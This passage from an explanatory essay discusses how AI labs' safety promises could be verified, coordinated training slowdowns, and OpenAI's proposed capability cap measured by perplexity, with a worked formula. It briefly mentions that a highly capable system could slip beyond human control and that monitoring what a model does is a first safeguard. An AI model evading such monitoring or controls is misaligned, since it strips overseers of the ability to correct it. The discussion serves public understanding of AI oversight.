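This is a good objection to relying on the promises, though not to making them. A company that logs every job its newest model runs could let an outsider inspect the log, and Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to give evaluators the kind of access that employees have. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the companies have so far withheld some of that access to protect their intellectual property. He also expects that a company could game a mandatory risk report.

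Limits that cover several companies would need even better checks. Anthropic wrote in June that any coordinated slowdown would require the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed. It offered treaties on nuclear missiles as a loose model. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician interviewed for Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, gave a slowdown "zero chance" because he thought some competitors would never agree. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back major training runs within six months, so his prediction was too confident. But each company acted alone and set its own terms, and neither could confirm what the other had stopped.

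### A limit on intelligence after all

On the day Amodei announced the waiting period, OpenAI proposed something much closer to a capability cap. Its *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company argues that even a system that tries to do what people want could be beyond their control if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits would rise as safeguards improve and people's own abilities grow. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each level, starting with their ability to reliably monitor what a model does.

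As a measure of level, OpenAI suggests perplexity, together with other tests. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay eight days earlier by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted developers to agree on shared measures of progress. Perplexity is a simple function of the loss $L$ that training reduces:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

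A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, which means that on average it is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely ones. Perplexity takes little computing to measure and is hard to dispute, as long as everyone uses the same unseen text and adjusts for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

OpenAI has not proposed a number, but a limit that allows AI to be smarter than people would almost certainly be above the level needed to build a successor, since agents have already matched a professional team at post-training a small model. Perplexity is also a poor measure of the ability to build a successor. Reinforcement learning, which did much to improve Athanor's model, rewards correct answers, so it can make a model much better at its tasks without making it any better at predicting text. Two models with the same perplexity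 could therefore differ widely in this ability.
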